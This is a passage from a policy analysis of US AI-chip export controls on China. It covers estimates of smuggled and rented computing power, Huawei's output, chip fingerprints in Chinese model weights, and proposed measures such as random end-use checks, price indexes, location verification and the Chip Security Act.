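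Counting rented chips removes much of that loss. Adding about 1 million H100e of remote access brings the actual total to 3 million, which is 10% to 23% less than the counterfactual in the 20% row and between 5% less and 20% more in the 15% row. This comparison assumes that Chinese companies would have rented nothing abroad without the controls, so it overstates how much of the loss renting made up for. Even so, remote access probably weakened the controls more than smuggling did up to the end of 2025, so the November 2026 rule on remote access could matter more than any arrest.

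Part of the loss also comes from the weakness of the chips China could buy legally. At the price later quoted to Chinese buyers for an H200, the money they spent on H20s would have bought about 670,000 H100e instead of 220,000. The difference of 450,000 H100e is as large as ChinaTalk's estimate of all smuggling. But ChinaTalk thinks the H20 may be better than an H100 at running finished models. If each of the nearly 1.5 million H20s counted as one H100 for that purpose, China's legal imports would rise from 460,000 to about 1.7 million H100e.

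### When a third of the stock is smuggled

Epoch AI's estimate that smugglers supplied about a third of China's computing power has been used to support opposite conclusions. Critics of enforcement take it as proof that the controls fail to stop a lot of smuggling. Nanos and colleagues call smuggling on this scale "undeniable" and argue for closing the gaps. The other reading is that the share is large because the controls closed most legal routes, while China's total stayed at about a tenth of the world's computing power.

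The share of smuggled chips is a poor measure of the controls' success. It would be zero with no controls, because nobody would need to smuggle, and zero with perfect controls. It can rise because smugglers bring in more chips or because legal imports fall. If Washington had let China buy another 2 million H100e legally and smugglers had still brought in 660,000, the share would have fallen from a third to about a sixth, although the controls would have been much weaker.

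The two readings compare China's total of about 2 million H100e with different benchmarks. With no smuggling, China would have had about 1.4 million. Without controls, it might have had 2.5 to 3.9 million, if its share of foreign chips had been 15% to 20%. On those figures, the controls achieved 45% to 76% of the reduction they would have achieved without smuggling. That supports both the claim that smuggling seriously weakened the controls and the claim that the controls had a substantial effect.

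The answer depends heavily on the smuggling estimate. If 1.6 million H100e were smuggled, the top of Epoch AI's interval, smuggled chips would make up more than half of the stock inside China, which would total about 3 million H100e. The controls would then have had little effect on China's computing power unless China would otherwise have bought at least about a fifth of the chips on sale.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

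Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that tighter controls only push China towards self-reliance. He said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to 50%. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that this share has since collapsed, while Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. Nvidia has an obvious interest in Huang's argument, but the figures are consistent with it.

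Revenue is a poor guide to computing power, however. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100e. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, or at most 6% given the uncertainty in the estimates. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached a similar figure of 4% for 2026, using assumptions it called very aggressive, including 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make about that many, so the high forecasts for Huawei have been more accurate so far.

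High-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory beside the processor, limits Huawei's production more than demand does. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted them in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of that year's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei relied on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

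Controls on finished chips therefore affect domestic substitution differently from controls on the equipment and parts that chipmakers need. Banning Nvidia's chips increases demand for Huawei's, but Huawei can't make many more while other controls restrict its suppliers. The Institute for Progress makes this point and adds that Beijing would create demand for Chinese chips anyway, for instance by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure.

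The controls left China with less computing power in 2026 even if Huawei would have made no chips without them. China could have replaced Huawei's 880,000 H100e by buying 3.8% of Nvidia's output, far less than it used to buy. But the objection that the controls help Huawei is mainly about later years. Extra revenue helps Huawei's suppliers expand, and according to Epoch AI, Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's chips find faults in its software that Huawei can then fix. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030.

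Rhodium Group modelled American computing power in 2030 as a multiple of what Chinese firms will have, under strict and looser controls.

| | Weak growth in Chinese chip output | Strong growth in Chinese chip output |
|---|---|---|
| Strict controls | 17 | 5 |
| Looser controls | 5 | 3 |

Strict controls leave a wider gap whether Chinese output grows strongly or weakly. But if strict controls caused the strong growth, and looser ones would have left it weak, the right comparison is between the top right and bottom left cells, and the gap is 5 in both. The controls would then have given the United States a larger lead before 2030, which Rhodium Group puts at twelve to one in 2027, but no advantage in 2030. The result therefore depends on whether strict controls speed up Chinese output, which these scenarios can't settle because they assume the growth rates instead of explaining them.

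### Strong models and what they reveal about chips

Chinese models are closer in performance to American ones than the difference in chips would suggest. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's best model led its Chinese counterpart by 2.7%. In July, Beijing-based Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which independent evaluators ranked third on a leading index, behind two American systems (Cain, 2026, *China has subverted the AI race*). The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese models are three to six months behind, while Freedom Frequency estimates six to nine months.

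If the computing power used for leading models grows about fivefold a year, a country with a seventh of its rival's computing power should be about 14 months behind. A shorter lag could mean that China has more chips than the estimates allow, but it could also have several other explanations.

A country's total computing power is a poor guide to how much goes into any single training run. Suppose American developers have 700,000 chips and Chinese developers have 100,000. If five equal American companies each use a third of their chips for training, each trains with about 47,000. If two equal Chinese companies each use two-thirds, each trains with about 33,000. The sevenfold national advantage shrinks to 1.4-fold for the best model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the remaining advantage appears in how many copies of a model a country can run across its economy,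 which a test of the best model does not measure.

Developers can also get better models without more chips. Scarcity gives Chinese companies a strong reason to use their chips efficiently, so a good model may even be a response to controls that restrict supply. Some of these companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Anthropic wants the US government to disrupt distillation and tighten chip controls, and it benefits from both measures because it competes with these companies. A model's quality depends on chips, engineering and distillation, and a test score doesn't show how much each contributed.

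Traces that chips leave in the models themselves are more direct evidence. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published on 12 November 2026, looked for these traces in models whose developers had released the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers first fill the weights with random numbers, whose pattern depends partly on the chip that generates them, and some of that pattern survives training. The researchers searched for the settings that best reproduced it. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. The researchers confirmed the match on real Blackwell chips for two of the six, including Kimi K3.

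Owen (2026) explains in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that the finding depends on inferring one number, the count of parallel threads that generated the weights. The researchers ruled out an AMD chip for only one of the models. The traces also come from when a developer created the weights, so they are evidence, but not proof, that Blackwell chips did the training. For example, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, Reuters reported that Huawei chips did some of the training for DeepSeek's V4, but Huawei did not specify which stage. DeepSeek could have created the weights on Blackwell chips and used Huawei's for later, less demanding stages.

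Kimi K3 is therefore weak evidence that Chinese companies no longer need American chips, since one of China's strongest models apparently began on them. It is also weak evidence that smuggling defeated the controls, because Chinese companies could legally rent Blackwell chips abroad when these models came out, and we can't tell from six models how many chips their developers had.

The dates may be some evidence of delay. Nvidia began shipping Blackwell chips at the very end of 2024, about 16 months before the first of the six models appeared. But some of that time went into training. Outsiders also can't run the same test on the leading American models, because their weights are secret, so they can't find out how much earlier those developers switched.

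## What an honest metric would need

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Even Nvidia now accepts that smuggling takes place, so the open question is how much it matters. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, listed smuggling, third-country intermediaries and remote access as separate concerns (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A metric that covered only one of these would improve whenever Chinese companies switched to another.

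An honest metric would also have to be able to show that the controls are failing, even if its publishers would prefer otherwise. The table lists six components. Much of the data already exists, but it is mostly privately held.

| Component | Data needed | Who holds them | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome and counterfactual | Computing power available to Chinese companies on a set date, and a rule for estimating what they would have had | Nvidia, server makers, BIS, Chinese companies | Choosing the rule after seeing the result |
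| Price index | Completed sales of fixed products in Shenzhen, Johor and the US | Dealers, buyers, lenders, courts | Sham sales between brokers |
| Seizures | Servers seized and consignments searched | Customs services, BIS | Searching easy consignments to raise the count |
| Random end-use checks | A list of exported chips, and visits to a random sample | Server makers, data centres, BIS | Warning the site, dummy servers, leaving buyers off the list |
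| Mirror statistics | Monthly values and quantities under narrow product codes | National customs services | False codes, or a government that stops publishing |
| Substitutes | Chips rented abroad, legal imports, Chinese production | Cloud companies, BIS, Huawei and other chipmakers | Renting through a foreign front company, inflated output figures |

### The outcome and the counterfactual

The outcome should be the usable computing power, in H100e, that Chinese companies have on a set date, whether the chips are in China or abroad. The bite of the controls is then

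bite = 1 − A / C

where A is that amount and C is what the companies would have had without the controls. For the end of 2025, A is about 3 million H100e and C is roughly 2.5 to 3.9 million, which puts the bite between −20% and 23%. A negative bite would mean that the controls had left China with more computing power, perhaps by speeding up domestic chipmaking, though it is more likely that the lowest estimate of C is wrong.

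An official who wants good news can pick assumptions that produce 3.9 million, while a critic can pick ones that produce 2.5 million, so analysts should publish the rule for calculating C before the year starts. For example, they could assume that China would have bought 15% to 20% of the foreign chips on sale, and report the results for both percentages every year.

The rule also has to specify which government's restrictions it removes. If Beijing admitted the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, China's total would rise by about a fifth without any change in American policy. An analyst who leaves Beijing's restrictions out of the counterfactual would credit Washington with their effect, then report that American controls had weakened when Beijing let the chips in.

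### Prices that buyers paid

Most published prices for smuggled servers are asking prices, and reporters describe the products loosely. An index would track a few exact specifications, such as a new eight-chip B300 server with a stated amount of memory, no warranty and delivery within two weeks, and compare each product's price only with its own earlier price. If the B300 rises 20% in a month, the H200 rises 5% and the A100 falls 10%, the index, an equally weighted geometric average, rises about 4%. A shift in sales from B300s to A100s would lower the average price per server but would not affect the index.

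Johor, the Malaysian state that has many of the region's data centres, belongs in the index because smugglers buy servers where they are legal and nearby. The premium splits into two parts:

Shenzhen / US = (Shenzhen / Johor) × (Johor / US)

Suppose a B300 server costs $3 million in Shenzhen, $790,000 in the United States and a hypothetical $700,000 in Johor. The Shenzhen price is then 3.8 times the US price and 4.3 times the Johor price. If data centres in Johor lose their Chinese tenants and sell servers at $600,000, the Shenzhen price is still 3.8 times the US price but rises to 5 times the Johor price. The reward for smuggling a server out of Malaysia has grown, but an index based only on US prices would not show this.

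Completed sales are hard to observe. The contracts that surface in court cases, loan filings and university procurement notices are not typical of the trade. Undercover purchases, the basis of American drug price data, would be far too expensive. A hundred B300 servers at $3 million each would cost $300 million, while BIS's 2025 budget was $191 million, according to Grunewald and Fist.

Renting is much cheaper than buying. At $5 to $8 per chip per hour, a thousand one-hour rentals of an eight-chip server would cost $40,000 to $64,000. A research institute could also run a standard speed test during the hour to measure quality directly. Rents, unlike purchase prices, don't reflect what buyers expect next year. The main weaknesses are that large companies sign long leases on other terms and that some Chinese providers may refuse foreign customers.

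### Searches as well as seizures

An honest metric would need the number of searches as well as the number of seizures. Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026 and 30 in October. Smuggled consignments may have become much rarer if officers searched 50 consignments of electronics to make the first find and 500 to make the second, or much more common if they searched 500 and then 50.

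Publishing the number of searches would help only if customs services separated random searches from those prompted by a tip or a suspicious document. Suppose officers find smuggled servers in 10 of 1,000 consignments one year and in 15 of 3,000 the next. Seizures have risen by half, but the hit rate has fallen from 1% to 0.5%. If the searches were random in both years, the lower hit rate would be good evidence that a smaller share of consignments contained smuggled servers. But if officers searched the most suspicious consignments in the first year and then added 2,000 less suspicious ones, the hit rate would have fallen even with no change in smuggling.

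An agency can lower its hit rate by searching shipments from well-known companies, or raise it by searching only after a tip. The hit rate from a small random sample, perhaps one consignment in every few hundred, would be harder to manipulate. Customs services would miss some seizures, though, because random searches would take up time that officers could have used to follow leads.

### Random end-use checks

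BIS already makes end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that goods are where the buyer said they would be and are used as declared. It chooses whom to check largely by risk. That is sensible for catching smugglers, but the failure rate among risky buyers can't be taken as an estimate for all buyers. Of the methods discussed here, only random selection gives a detection rate with a known denominator.

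If a share q of sites has chips missing, the chance that n randomly chosen sites all pass is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 3% and n at 100, that chance is about 5%. So if inspectors visit 100 random sites and find nothing wrong, they can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 3% of sites have chips missing.

| Random sites visited, all of which pass | Share of sites that may still have chips missing (95% confidence) |
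|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If two of the 100 sampled sites fail, the upper limit rises to about 6%. These limits hardly depend on the total number of sites, so a sample of 300 is about as informative for 50,000 sites as for 5,000.

Inspectors should visit every very large site and sample the rest, because the share of sites with missing chips can differ from the share of chips missing. In the Supermicro case, a single buyer allegedly took about 80,000 chips. If that buyer were one of 1,000 sites, a random sample of 100 would miss it nine times out of ten. Suppose 20 sites hold 80% of the chips, and inspectors check all of them and a random 100 of the others. If every site passes, the missing chips could still amount to about 3% of the remaining 20%, or 0.6% of the total, provided that the sites with missing chips are of ordinary size.

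Another approach is to draw serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. Suppose suppliers have exported 1 million chips to a region, inspectors look for 500 of them, and 15 are missing. The best estimate is that 30,000 chips are missing in total, with a 95% interval of about 17,000 to 49,000. If authorities and journalists already knew about 6,000 of these, the detection rate would be 20%, with a range of 12% to 35%. The most influential assumption in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is a detection rate of roughly 10% to 60%, which 500 inspections could replace with a measured rate.

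The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise a missing chip. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that compliance staff counted dummy servers as real ones. If inspectors notice only half of such deceptions, a clean sample of 100 sites could still mean that up to about 6% of sites have missing chips, instead of 3%. Running a short test on each server and reading its serial number electronically would catch most dummies. Refusals also add uncertainty. If 10 of 100 sites turn inspectors away and the other 90 pass, the failure rate in the sample could be anything from zero to 10%, and an honest report would give both figures.

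Nobody outside the industry has a complete list to draw the sample from. Grunewald and Fist propose that BIS use its existing powers to make companies report each export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. C4ADS also wants officials to verify end users after the sale. But a list of exports would omit undeclared chips smuggled out of the United States, so even a perfect sample would capture only chips diverted from declared buyers.

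The pay for such a programme would be modest. If an officer could make 30 visits a year, 500 visits would take 17 officers. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) assumes an average of $240,000 for each new BIS employee, so 17 officers would cost about $4 million a year before travel, little more than the price of one B300 server in Shenzhen. Hiring officers and getting access would be harder than paying them, because a single officer has covered all of Southeast Asia and an American official cannot enter a data centre in Malaysia without permission.

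### Trade records and substitutes

China records far more server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia records as exports to China, but harmless differences in record-keeping can widen that gap. Comparing the two countries' records for an ordinary product, such as laptops, would help estimate the effect of these differences. As a hypothetical example, China's recorded imports of Malaysian laptops might be 1.5 times what Malaysia records as exports. If the same ratio held for servers, Malaysia's $0.6 billion of recorded server exports in 2024 and 2025 would appear in China's data as $0.9 billion. China recorded $3.8 billion, so $2.9 billion would remain unexplained. Any analyst with access to both countries' customs data could calculate the real laptop ratio.

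Monthly figures matter because rules change within a year. A jump in the adjusted gap in the month after a new restriction would be much stronger evidence of evasion than an annual total. Smugglers can declare servers as components, so the index should include the customs codes for both. Governments can also stop publishing trade data, as Russia did with its detailed figures after 2022. If China did the same, a metric that depended on its customs data would lose the adjusted gap when it was most needed.

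The last component covers all substitutes for smuggled chips, namely rented chips, legal imports and Chinese-made processors. BIS should soon learn much more about renting from licence applications under the November 2026 rule, and it could publish totals without naming customers. Those totals would still leave out companies that rent through foreign partners or claim the exemption for recommendation systems.

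Analysts need to avoid counting a chip twice. If a Chinese company rents a server in Johor in January and smugglers take it to Shenzhen in June, it should appear only once in each month's total, and serial numbers are the simplest way to ensure this. Analysts should also publish separate totals for training models and for running finished ones, because chips such as the H20 count for much more in the second total.

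### Locating a chip from a distance

Inspectors could make far fewer visits if chips reported their own location. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* says export control officials have no reliable way to learn where chips are, and favours a method that times a signal, which Erich Grunewald describes in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A trusted server in a known place sends a message to a chip, the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay.

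Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within 4 milliseconds, counting the trip both ways, must be within 600 kilometres of it. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds, and longer in practice because signals in optical cable are slower and cables don't run straight. An owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive faster than light allows, so the method can prove that a chip is near the server but not that it is far away.

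The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports mandatory location verification, puts the method's median accuracy at about 60 miles, enough to tell countries apart in almost every case. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 servers could cover the world and that Nvidia would only need to issue a software update for the chips. Researchers have made the method work on an H100. In principle, an update could also reach chips Nvidia has already exported, but smugglers would be unlikely to install it.

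Silence is therefore the hardest result to interpret, since a chip that fails to reply may be in Shenzhen, broken, in storage or cut off from the internet for security. Inspectors can estimate how many silent chips have been diverted by visiting a random sample of them. Suppose 100,000 chips outside the United States should reply and 3,000 don't. If inspectors look for 100 of the silent chips and 20 are missing, the estimate is 600 diverted chips, with a range of about 380 to 880. Inspectors would need thousands of visits to get an equally precise answer by sampling from all 100,000. The smaller sample is enough only if the replies are genuine, because diverted chips with faked replies would be counted as safely in place.

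Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require cloud companies based outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Customers can use the tool to prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 and says it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The tool is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

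The 100,000 figure is weak evidence about diversion because it is less than 2% of the 5.9 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 alone, and customers who enrolled voluntarily are probably the least likely to smuggle. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start, which models it will cover or what the penalty for refusing will be. The tool relies on signed reports from the chips themselves, which Nvidia supports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Voltgrid News also relays warnings that a well-funded adversary could make a chip appear to be somewhere else, and that a chip's location does not show who is using it. For example, a Chinese company renting a verified server in Johor would pass every test.

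### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make chip tracking a legal requirement. In June, Huizenga (2026) proposed adding a version of it to the House defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The amendment would have the Commerce Department report to Congress within 210 days on which methods work and issue a final rule within a year. The rule would require exporters to secure advanced chips with a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. On-site audits, statements by trusted American companies and timed signals would all qualify.

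Two provisions are especially useful for measurement. Commerce could keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, which would provide the missing list for random checks. It would also have to estimate the cost of defeating the tracking on a large scale, which would help analysts decide how far to trust the results. The version does not apply to chips inside the United States, so it would not track chips that a smuggler buys there and ships without a declaration.

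The House Foreign Affairs Committee backed the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. *Tech* (2026), an article posted by Sen. Jim Banks's office, reported in July that the Senate's defence bill would probably include it. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure will probably become law. If the final text keeps the June deadlines, the rule would come around the end of 2027 and useful data in 2028.

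### Security, privacy and cost

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location software would give attackers a new way into the systems that the chips run. Nvidia made a related objection to remote shutdown in August 2025, saying its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill rules out requiring a kill switch. That answers Nvidia's objection but only part of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's, because software that only reports a location can still have flaws. Huizenga's version of the bill orders a study of whether each method introduces new weaknesses.

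Foreign customers may object even if the software is secure. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* warns that a government mandate would make buyers suspect growing American control over their computing. A metric needs only totals by country, so an independent body could hold the detailed records and publish the totals. But the proposed record would name the user of each chip, which a foreign bank or ministry might refuse to disclose. Some might buy Huawei chips instead, and the tracking would then change the market it was meant to measure.

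The dispute over feasibility has narrowed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but less than three weeks later it made its own tracking compulsory for some customers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports Bloomberg's view that this departed from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

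The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May that the bill would cost BIS $12 million between 2026 and 2031, enough for ten more employees. It also expected the private sector's cost to stay below $214 million a year, but that estimate covers only the cost of answering the department's requests for information. The office does not count new conditions on export licences as a mandate, so it left out the cost of building and running the tracking.

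### Tips from insiders

Employees of a server maker or a front company may know about diversion that no inspector would notice. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would reward people who tell BIS about illegal exports. It passed the Senate unanimously on 20 May 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, but still needs House approval. Sen. Mark Warner's office, in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), expects the programme to increase reporting. Grunewald and Fist suggest the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for financial fraud as a model. That programme has paid out over $2.2 billion since 2011. Rewards are 10% to 30% of the penalty, so the penalties must have totalled between $7 billion and $22 billion.

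The number of tips would be a poor measure of smuggling, since it would jump as soon as the rewards began. Combined with random checks, though, tips could help count hidden cases. Capture-recapture fails on the published lists of smuggling cases because they draw on the same journalism, but a random sample doesn't depend on which sites insiders have reported. Suppose insiders have correctly reported 30 sites, and random visits find 10 sites with missing chips, two of which insiders had reported. Insiders would then have reported about a fifth of such sites, which implies 150 in total. With an overlap of only two, the range is about 54 to 1,200, so this method would need many more visits to be useful.

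### Who keeps the score

In the 1970s, the American social scientist Donald Campbell argued that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to track, an idea now known as Campbell's law. One of his examples was President Nixon's crackdown on crime, which led police to leave crimes unrecorded or record them as less serious, so the crime figures improved but were no longer a good measure of crime.

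The pressure that distorts seizure counts would also affect end-use checks, because an agency that has to show few missing chips has a reason to inspect trustworthy buyers. Under the Chip Security Act, BIS would have a conflict of interest because it would both require chip tracking and report to Congress on how well it works. Nvidia has the same conflict, since it sells the chips, runs the tracking tool and counts the machines at its customers' sites.

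BIS would still have to do much of the work, because it has the legal powers and the contacts with foreign governments. But another body, such as Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, could draw the random sample, keep it secret until the day of each visit and publish the results. BIS could then no longer choose which sites to count, but it could still influence the findings through the quality of its inspections, so the auditor's staff should join some visits.

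The scorer should also say in advance what would count as failure. For example, the controls might be said to have worked if the whole 95% range for the bite lies above 10%, and to have failed if the whole range lies below 10%, with any other result undetermined. The result for the end of 2025 would be undetermined, because the bite ranges from −20% to 23% even if the actual total is fixed at 3 million H100e. If that total could be anywhere from 2.2 to 4 million, the range becomes −60% to 44%. That is somewhat too wide, since the errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction, but a single figure such as 15% would be misleading.

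The defence bill is a good reason to decide this soon. Faisal reports that one provision would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. American rules already forbid those sales, so the law itself should not reduce the number of servers arriving. It might still raise prices in Shenzhen, because buyers who had hoped for a relaxation would expect a longer shortage. Officials could then cite the higher premium as proof that the law works. A statement published beforehand could exclude price rises in the first few months as evidence unless rents rise too.

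### A scorecard for 2026

The readings below come from the best public figures. Several describe earlier years because nobody has published a 2026 figure.

| Signal | Reading | Rival explanations | Missing datum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | About 3 million H100e at the end of 2025, from 20% above to 23% below the estimated level without controls | Beijing's limits, lower Chinese investment | A total for 2026 on the same definition |
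| B300 price | About 4 to 5.5 times the US price in early December, up from 1.2 in late 2025 | Growing demand, speculation by brokers, shortage of H200s | Completed sales, and the US price for immediate delivery |
| B300 rent | Up nearly 10% in China after the November rule, while an international index fell 7% | Index already falling, earlier action by Nvidia | Rents on identical terms in Shenzhen, Johor and the US |
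| Seizures | 102 servers worth about $25 million at Kuala Lumpur airport | More smuggling, better searches, buyers outside China | Number of consignments searched, and their destination |
| Prosecutions | Two large US cases charged in 2026, alleging at least $810 million of exports to China in 2023–2025 | Investigators catching up with old shipments | Shipments made in 2026 |
| End-use checks | No random sample | Dummy servers or advance warning can produce a pass | Pass rate for randomly chosen chips |
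| Location tracking | More than 100,000 GPUs in Nvidia's tool | Honest customers enrol first | Chips that should report, and how many don't |
| Mirror statistics | $3.2 billion Malaysian server gap for 2024–2025 | Country-of-origin rules, ordinary servers | Monthly gap compared with laptops |
| Remote access | About 1 million H100e at the end of 2025 | Undiscovered projects, double counting | Volumes in BIS licence applications |
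| Chinese chips | 880,000 H100e forecast for Huawei in 2026 | Beijing would have subsidised output anyway | Actual output and memory supply |

Some of these gaps could close within weeks because someone already has the data. Malaysian customs officers know roughly how many consignments they searched, Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold outside the United States, and brokers in Johor know what a B300 server costs today. The laptop comparison would take an analyst a few days. Random checks would take much longer to organise, but only they could replace the assumed detection rate behind the smuggling estimates with a measured one.
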